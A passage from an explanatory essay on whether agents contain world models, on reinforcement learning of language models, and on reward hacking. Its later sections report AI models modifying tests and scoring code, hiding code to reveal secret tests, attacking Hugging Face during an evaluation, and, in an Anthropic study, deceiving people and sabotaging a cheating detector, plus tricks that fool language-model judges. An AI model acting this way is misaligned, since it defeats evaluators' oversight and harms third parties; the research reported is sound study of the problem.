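*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the extraction theorem in three ways. One extension covers agents that choose at random. A robot that tosses a coin to decide whether to turn left or right will succeed half the time at every value of k, which is always at least half the best possible rate, yet its choices reveal nothing about the door. The theorem therefore requires δ to be below one half. The guarantee is also weaker for these agents. With 100 tries and δ = 0.1, the maximum error for the door rises from 0.048 to 0.074.

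The theorem also holds when the agent cannot see the true state of its environment, even if every state looks the same. Cifuentes explains that the goals in the proof have no time limit, so an agent can do as well as possible by wandering at random until it reaches the right place. Its only real decision is still the first one, and it needs to know the probability to make it.

An agent can achieve such a goal without being able to tell, because the goals refer to true states. If they referred to observations instead, an agent that saw the same thing everywhere could be optimal without knowing anything about the environment. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for taking too long might make the theorem false. The extension is mathematically sound, but we learn little from it about how an agent copes with missing information.

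The third extension simplifies the goals. "At most 70 openings in 100 tries" covers a huge number of sequences of successes and failures. Cifuentes needs only goals with two alternatives, such as three openings in a row or one failure. If each try succeeds with probability 0.7, a competent robot will prefer three openings in a row (0.7³ = 0.343) to one failure (0.3), but will prefer one failure to four openings in a row (0.7⁴ = 0.240). If p is the unknown probability of success, these choices imply that p³ ≥ 1 − p and p⁴ ≤ 1 − p, so p is between 0.682 and 0.725. A goal of depth 9 is enough to establish these bounds.

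### Information in a policy and information in use

A proof of this kind shows that someone can recover a model from the agent's choices, not that the agent uses one. An enormous table that listed a good first action for every goal would satisfy the extraction theorem without predicting anything. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem proves that a policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it.

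They also argue that the model must be present in a network's internal activity, because that activity determines the policy. This is true of the activity across all goals, but the activity for any one goal only has to contain the choice between left and right. The model appears only when a researcher combines the choices made for many goals. The arrows in DRC's memory are stronger evidence that an agent uses a model, because researchers could read a plan from the network at a single moment, edit it and change where the agent went.

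Richens and colleagues think such editing experiments risk circular reasoning, because expecting an agent to adjust sensibly when someone changes its internal picture of the world already assumes that it has a causal model. The objection would be fair if researchers took success for granted. But edits can fail, as many of those to DRC did, so an edit that produces the predicted action is evidence of such a model.

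Yamin and colleagues come closer to proving something about what is inside an agent. They study agents that must work out from experience which of several environments they are in. Suppose two buildings have identical junctions, but the exit is to the left in one and to the right in the other. An agent that does well in both must reach the junction with different information in its memory depending on the building. Suppose it always reaches the junction, a wrong turn lowers its discounted return by 1, and its average return in each building is at most 0.1 below the best possible. It can then turn the wrong way at most a tenth of the time in either building. The distributions of its memory states at the junction in the two buildings must therefore differ by at least 0.8, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap.

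A single stored digit would be enough for this, so the result is far from proving that the agent has a model. Yamin and colleagues therefore add a second theorem. If an agent's memory contains enough information to estimate how well each action would serve a suitable set of test goals, one can decode the probabilities of the next state from that memory. But they choose test goals whose values are averages over the possible next states. A memory that predicts those values already contains predictions about the next state, so the theorem's assumption is close to its conclusion.

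### How general an agent has to be

Most of the agents described so far pursue one fixed goal. MuZero's objective in chess is to win, and it cannot be given the goal of losing a bishop at most 70 times in 100 games. The extraction theorem therefore does not apply to it, and any evidence that such an agent has a model must come from another source.

Richens and colleagues reply that the full range of goals is unnecessary. To recover one probability to a given precision, their proof uses only a small set of goals, which grows in proportion to the number of tries. Their experiment also suggests that good average performance may be enough. These replies are useful for agents that accept instructions, but the remaining goals are unusual. Few designers would train a robot to bet on how often a door opens, and being good at ordinary tasks does not guarantee that a robot can make such bets well.

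The small test environment had 2,000 combinations of state, action and result (20 × 5 × 20). A video game has far too many to test one by one, and a researcher would need another way to decide which states to treat as the same.

Finally, a recovered model may cover only the parts of the environment that matter to the agent's goals. The causal theorem recovers only variables that affect the score, and the extraction theorem allows an agent to ignore rare events. This doesn't make the model defective, since, as Zhu points out, a model needs to capture only the properties relevant to its purpose. But a proof about one set of goals does not show that an agent understands its environment in general.

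### Othello and the map of Manhattan

Experiments on networks trained to continue sequences give mixed evidence about whether good performance produces a coherent model. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, using only lists of moves, without the board or the rules. Probes, which are classifiers trained on the network's internal activity, could still identify which squares held which discs. Neel Nanda later found that even a linear probe could do this if its labels distinguished the current player's discs from the opponent's, instead of black from white.

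When the researchers then edited the internal board, the network changed its predictions to moves that would be legal on the edited board, even if no legal game could reach that position. Richens and Everitt consider this behaviour much like that of a causal model. A year later, Richens and colleagues adopted a stricter definition, which requires a world model to predict how the board will change as well as represent its current state.

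Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested whether networks had coherent world models without looking inside them. They trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. The networks nearly always produced legal turns, and usually found valid routes between new pairs of places. But a network with a coherent map should also pass two other tests. If two journeys end at the same junction and have the same destination, the network should accept the same continuations for both. If they end at different junctions, and a continuation is possible from only one of them, the network should accept it after the journey that ends there and reject it after the other.

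The networks often failed these tests. When the researchers reconstructed the map that a network's predictions implied, it contained streets that did not exist, some of which crossed over others in impossible ways. Because of such errors, networks trained on efficient routes often failed to reach the destination when the researchers forced them to take detours, while a network trained on random journeys did much better. In Othello, too, a network trained on randomly generated games was far more coherent than one trained on championship games.

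A network can predict the next step accurately despite these faults because different states often allow the same next step. For example, two junctions may both permit a left or right turn, and a network that confuses them will make no mistake until later in the journey. This resembles the exception for agents that look one step ahead, although that theorem concerns choosing actions rather than predicting sequences. Random journeys visit many more combinations of streets, so they expose more of the differences between junctions.

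In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested whether a network would apply what it had learned to a related task. They trained a network to predict the orbits of planets, which it did very accurately, and then trained it a little further to predict the forces acting on them. A network that had learned Newton's laws should have done this easily, but this one predicted the forces poorly. When the researchers looked for formulas that matched its predictions, they found nonsensical laws of gravity that differed from one sample of solar systems to another.

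The extra training makes this result harder to interpret, because a little training may not bring out the right information even if a network contains it. Even so, the network did not use Newton's laws when they would have helped. Orbits are regular enough that the network could continue them accurately without representing the forces that produce them.

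## Language models trained by reinforcement learning

Researchers trained the Othello and planetary-orbit networks only to continue sequences. Developers of large language models start the same way, using text. The network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and training raises the probability of the token that follows in the text. The result is called a base model. Many developers then train it by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics with a known result or code with tests.

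During reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, the language model is a policy. It observes the text so far, acts by adding a token, and receives a reward when the answer is complete. For a mathematics problem, predicting the environment is trivial because the next state is just the old text plus the new token. Researchers disagree about whether the reward leads a model to new ways of solving problems or only makes it use the ones it learned from text more often.

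### The reward and the update in DeepSeek-R1-Zero

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained the model DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The team started from a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and skipped the usual step of training it on examples of good answers. The reward gave equal weight to getting the final answer right and to putting the reasoning and the answer between the required tags. It did not depend on how the model reasoned. The team avoided using a neural network to score the reasoning because they had seen models learn to exploit such scorers.

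Their learning method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has no value function. The model writes a group of answers to each question, and GRPO compares each answer's reward rᵢ with the others:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

Aᵢ is called the advantage. Suppose the model answers "What is 17 × 24?" four times and uses the tags correctly each time.

| Answer | Accuracy reward | Format reward | Total | Advantage |
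|---|---|---|---|---|
| 408 | 1 | 1 | 2 | +1.73 |
| 398 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.58 |
| 418 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.58 |
| 308 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.58 |

The mean reward is 1.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Training makes the tokens of the first answer more probable and those of the other three less probable. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so a useless remark in a correct answer receives as much credit as the decisive step. Useless rules shared the credit in a similar way when the learning tank won a duel. GRPO also limits the size of each change and penalises large departures from a recent copy of the model.

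If three of the four answers had been right, each correct answer would have had an advantage of only 0.58, so GRPO reinforces a rare success more strongly than a common one. If all four had earned the same reward, the model would have had nothing to learn from. GRPO can therefore directly strengthen only what the model already produces at least occasionally.

### What changed during training

Guo and colleagues trained the model for 10,400 steps, each using 16 answers to each of 32 questions. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Its answers grew much longer. It increasingly checked its results, abandoned approaches and tried others, although it received no reward for doing so. In one example, an intermediate version stopped partway through an equation, wrote that this was an "aha moment" and started again.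 The team counted ten words that suggest reflection, such as "wait", "mistake" and "check", and found five to seven times as many as at the start of training.

Nobody wrote this behaviour into the reward, but Guo and colleagues had left out the worked examples because they expected the model to find better ways of reasoning without them.

The word counts are also hard to interpret because a longer answer will contain more of these words even if the model uses them at the same rate. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000. But at step 8,200 the team doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens, and both length and accuracy jumped. Longer answers may therefore explain some of the late rise in "wait".

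*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives another possible reason why answers grow longer during training. The usual form of GRPO divides an answer's effect on training by its number of tokens. With an advantage of −0.58, a wrong answer of 100 tokens receives a penalty of 0.0058 per token, but one of 1,000 tokens receives only 0.00058. Training therefore favours longer wrong answers over shorter ones. When Liu and colleagues removed this bias and a related one, wrong answers stopped getting steadily longer. This makes length weak evidence that a model has learned to think more carefully.

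### One attempt or 256

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested whether trained models can solve problems that their base models cannot. They gave each model many attempts and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded, a measure called pass@k for k attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

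1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Suppose training makes a model much better at problem A but worse at problem B.

| | Base model, 1 attempt | Trained model, 1 attempt | Base model, 256 attempts | Trained model, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem A | 5% | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| Problem B | 2% | 0.01% | 99.4% | 2.5% |
| Average | 3.5% | 30% | 99.7% | 51.3% |

Yue and colleagues found that models trained by reinforcement learning solved more problems than their base models when allowed a few attempts at each problem, but fewer when allowed tens or hundreds. This held across several families of models, in mathematics, programming and problems with images. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts at each problem. In a separate training run, accuracy on the training problems rose from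 26.1 to 42.5 per cent with one attempt, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

A base model might get the right number by luck, so Yue and colleagues read its reasoning on the hardest problems it had solved. On a test of school arithmetic, it produced at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems, compared with 23 of 25 for the trained model. On the AIME problems, the trained model solved almost nothing that the base model could not. They also report that the base model gave high probabilities to the trained model's answers, but this test covered only two problems.

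One group of researchers concluded that current reinforcement learning makes models find good solutions more reliably without adding new ways of reasoning. Distillation, in which a model learns from the written reasoning of a stronger one, raised performance for every number of attempts per problem that they tested. They left open whether much more reinforcement learning would do the same.

Nvidia researchers offered one reply in *ProRL* (2025). They trained a small model for over 2,000 steps on a wider mix of tasks, including logic puzzles. The trained model solved some tasks that the starting model had failed in every attempt. The gains were largest where the starting model was weakest, and some mathematics tests showed little or no gain when the models were allowed many attempts. The starting model had already learned from a stronger model's reasoning, so it was not an ordinary base model.

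A model may have a strategy even if it fails a problem 256 times. A model that succeeds once in a million attempts will almost certainly fail all 256, and if training then raised its success rate to a half, it would seem to have invented a strategy it already had. Pass@k also counts solved problems rather than strategies, so it misses new ways of solving problems the model could already solve. *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models* (2026) includes a benchmark better suited to this question, in which every problem has several valid procedures and each solution is labeled with the one it uses. The paper does not test reinforcement learning on this benchmark.

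Reinforcement learning can build new strategies by repeatedly selecting among a model's outputs. A base model may practically never produce a strategy that needs several unusual steps. But if training first rewards the steps separately on easier problems, each one can become common before the model has to combine them. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that ordering problems in a curriculum can take models beyond what their base models can do. AlphaZero's repeated training likewise produced strategies that its untrained network would practically never have played in full.

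### Where "wait" comes from

Liu and colleagues also gave DeepSeek-V3-Base 500 mathematics questions before any reinforcement learning. It already wrote "wait" and "aha", and sometimes decided to verify its work. R1-Zero did so more often, but its answers with such reflections were not necessarily more accurate. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the base model had been trained on much written reasoning, including web pages with answers generated by OpenAI's models. The self-correction in DeepSeek's example was therefore not new to the model.

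Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, traced the word "wait" through the training of many models. Eighteen were trained by reinforcement learning from base models that almost never wrote the word. Their accuracy on a mathematics test rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but only one began to use "wait" more than once in 20,000 tokens. By contrast, when developers trained similar base models on written reasoning, 13 of 14 adopted the word.

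OLMo-3's developers released versions of the model from every stage of training, so researchers can trace when the word "wait" became common in its output. The word appeared about 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens after the first stage and 4.03 times after the second, which included examples of step-by-step reasoning. Reinforcement learning then raised the rate from about 5 to nearly 13. Kou and colleagues also gave the model partial solutions, some correct and some with an arithmetic error. After reinforcement learning, the model's use of words such as "wait" better distinguished the incorrect solutions from the correct ones, but the model also wrote these words more readily in general.

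This is good evidence about the origin of a word but weaker evidence about the origin of checking, since a model can check a result without writing that it is doing so. Some of the large gains in accuracy may also come from learning to respond to a particular prompt rather than learning to reason. One base model in the study scored only 10.8 per cent, partly because the prompt did not suit it. Liu and colleagues had found that another model averaged 0 per cent on five mathematics tests with DeepSeek's prompt and 38.2 per cent with the question alone.

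### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

The words a model writes may not reveal what it has computed internally. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) examines how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. A model that produces one token at a time could write most of the second line before looking for a rhyme, or it could choose the rhyme first and write towards it.

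The researchers approximated parts of the network with a more readable substitute, made up of "features" that tend to respond to recognisable ideas. In one couplet, the first line ended with "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model wrote any of the second line, which it then ended with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature at that point, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. When they added a feature for "green", the line led naturally to "green", although this did not rhyme. In a test on 25 poems, similar edits produced the chosen final word about 70 per cent of the time.

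The edits changed the whole line to suit the new ending, which would be hard to explain if they had only disrupted the model. The model evidently stored a target word and used it to choose the words before it, which is planning in a modest sense. Two candidate words were active at the same time, as two routes can be in the Sokoban agent, but the experiment did not show that the model predicted the lines they would lead to and compared them.

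The readable substitute also leaves out part of what the network does, and the researchers found satisfying explanations for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They did not compare the model before and after reinforcement learning. The model could have learned to plan rhymes by learning to predict the text of poems, since a word early in a line is easier to predict if one knows how the line will end.

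### Models that cheat on tests

Training a model on checkable answers rewards any output that passes the check. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that several models tried to get high scores on programming and research tasks without doing the work. They modified the tests or the scoring code, or found an existing answer that the scorer used for comparison. METR had tried to make the tasks resistant to cheating.

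Evolved programs had also exploited faulty scoring, but they contained nothing that represented what their designers wanted. The language models could describe what users intended and, when asked, said that they would not cheat, but they did not reliably act accordingly.

A year later, cheating made it difficult to measure a model's ability at all. METR often summarises this ability as a 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR estimates this by giving the model over 100 programming tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day. METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested in the same way. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the secret tests. In another, it extracted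 source code that described the expected answer.

| How METR counts attempts that cheated | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | – |

Each method answers a different question. Counting cheating as failure estimates how often the model completes tasks as instructed, but it may have been able to solve some of them honestly. Counting it as success measures the ability to get a passing score. Leaving out those attempts sounds neutral, but it removed all the data for several long tasks that the estimate depends on. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measure. It also thinks that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate is not a fixed property of the model. (OpenAI had to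 approve METR's post before publication, though METR says that this did not alter its conclusions.)

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a security evaluation attacked the AI company Hugging Face. METR later concluded that the agents' main goal seemed to be to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

### Effects beyond the exploited task

Learning to cheat on one kind of task may also change how a model behaves elsewhere. In November 2025, Anthropic researchers tested this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew could be cheated on. One trick was to end the program early with a signal that made the tests appear to have passed.

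Once the model had learned to cheat, it also behaved worse in tests unrelated to getting code to pass, for example by deceiving people or cooperating with attackers. When the researchers asked it to help write a program to detect such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 per cent of attempts. Ordinary training for helpfulness and harmlessness improved its behaviour in conversation, but problems remained in tasks where it could take actions.

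The researchers then repeated the training with an instruction saying that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated, but the wider effects largely disappeared. This suggests that the harm came less from the trick itself than from what the model associated with it. A model trained on human writing has learned that people who cheat often do other bad things, but also that exploiting a test with permission isn't wrong. The experiment does not measure how often this happens in normal training, because the researchers supplied the tricks and chose the vulnerable tasks.

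### When a proxy reward can be exploited

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, examined whether designers could choose a simplified reward that is safe to maximise. They call a proxy reward hackable if an agent could change its policy in a way that increases the proxy but decreases the true reward. In symbols, if J is the expected total reward, there are two policies π and π′ for which

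J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π).

Suppose a robot cleans *a* bedrooms and *b* kitchens, and its owner values both kinds of room equally. The true reward is *a* + *b*, but the designer's proxy counts kitchens double, giving *a* + 2*b*. If the robot cleans two more kitchens and three fewer bedrooms, the proxy rises by 1 and the true reward falls by 1.

The general proof uses the same geometry. A policy's expected reward is a sum of how often it takes each action in each state, weighted by the reward for doing so. If the proxy and true rewards, treated as sets of weights, point in different directions, and a policy can vary slightly in every direction, some small change will raise the expected proxy reward and lower the expected true reward. Over the set of all policies, including those that choose at random, a proxy is therefore unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly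 as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. This means a simplified reward that ignores something important is hackable.

Limiting the available policies can make a proxy reward safe to optimize. If a cleaning robot can choose only between cleaning no rooms, one room of each kind, or two of each kind, the proxy and true rewards rank its options in the same order. Where the theorem applies, it proves only that some policy change would raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward, not that training will find that change or that the loss will be large.

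Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested when agents exploit faulty rewards. They used nine faulty, or proxy, rewards in four simulated environments and varied the agents' ability, for example by changing the size of the network or the length of training. More capable agents often earned more proxy reward but less true reward. In one simulation, a learned policy controlled a car joining a motorway. The true aim was to shorten the average journey, but the proxy rewarded the average speed of all the cars. Smaller networks let the car join, while larger ones stopped it on the slip road so that the more numerous cars on the motorway could keep moving fast.

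In several cases the true reward fell abruptly once the agents' ability passed a threshold. Someone who had tested only the weaker agents would have seen both rewards improve together and had no reason to expect a fall.

### Forecasting which exploit a model will learn

There may be signs inside a model before its behaviour suddenly changes. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) describes a score calculated during training from a fixed set of answers that pass the proxy but fail the true criterion. Some versions of a model that had a high score but cheated less than 5 per cent of the time were cheating 37 per cent of the time 20 steps later. Versions that had a low score but already cheated 15 to 30 per cent of the time reached only 25 per cent. The score therefore gave information that the current rate of cheating did not, though it could be used only after training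 had started.

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) forecast, before reinforcement learning began, which loopholes a model would find. They trained a small model on mathematics problems, with a second language model judging its answers. Such judges sometimes accept an answer consisting only of an opening bracket or the words "Thought process:". For each trick, they measured how often the starting model produced it and how often the judge accepted it, then multiplied the two rates.

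With 256 answers per training step, a trick that makes up 2 per cent of answers and fools the judge 61 per cent of the time should earn about 3.1 rewards per step. One that makes up 0.5 per cent and fools the judge 90 per cent of the time should earn about 1.2. The first is easier to learn even though the judge rejects it more often. In the 12 main runs where the model learned to exploit the judge, the first trick to take hold was always the one with the highest product of initial frequency and judge error rate. The judge's error rate alone identified that trick in six runs, and initial frequency alone identified it in two.

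The model exploited the judge only when the problems were hard. GRPO scores each attempt relative to others in its group, so an accepted trick gets a larger advantage when honest attempts usually fail. The forecast was less useful for predicting a later change in several runs, when a trick that the judge accepted more often replaced the first one.

Lyu and colleagues had to introduce the tricks by training the model on examples of them. Before that training, only 19 of 174,760 answers contained any of the 14 kinds of trick they studied, and the model did not learn to cheat within 300 steps. Their result supports a simple account of which known trick spreads first, but a larger model in a longer run might find one that is not among the 14.

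In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) forecast the first training step at which a model will cheat in at least half of its answers. For each programming problem, their simulator tracks only the probabilities that the model will answer correctly, cheat or do something else, rather than the network's billions of parameters. It repeatedly draws simulated answers from these probabilities and updates the probabilities as training would. It estimates the size of the updates from a few real training runs.

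The simulator was fitted to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters. It then forecast the median starting time for eight new training set-ups of a model with 4 billion parameters, with a typical error of 11.3 per cent. Estimates from five real runs of each new set-up had an error of 23.5 per cent, because runs of the same set-up varied so much. A model that cheated more at the start did not always reach the halfway point sooner. The order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of answers per problem also mattered, and presenting easy problems before hard ones made cheating worse.

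Deng and colleagues used the simulator to choose an order of problems that let a model train almost twice as long before cheating took over. But the simulator needs earlier runs in the same environment and a reliable way to recognise cheating. They also tested it on only two loopholes, both of which they already knew about.
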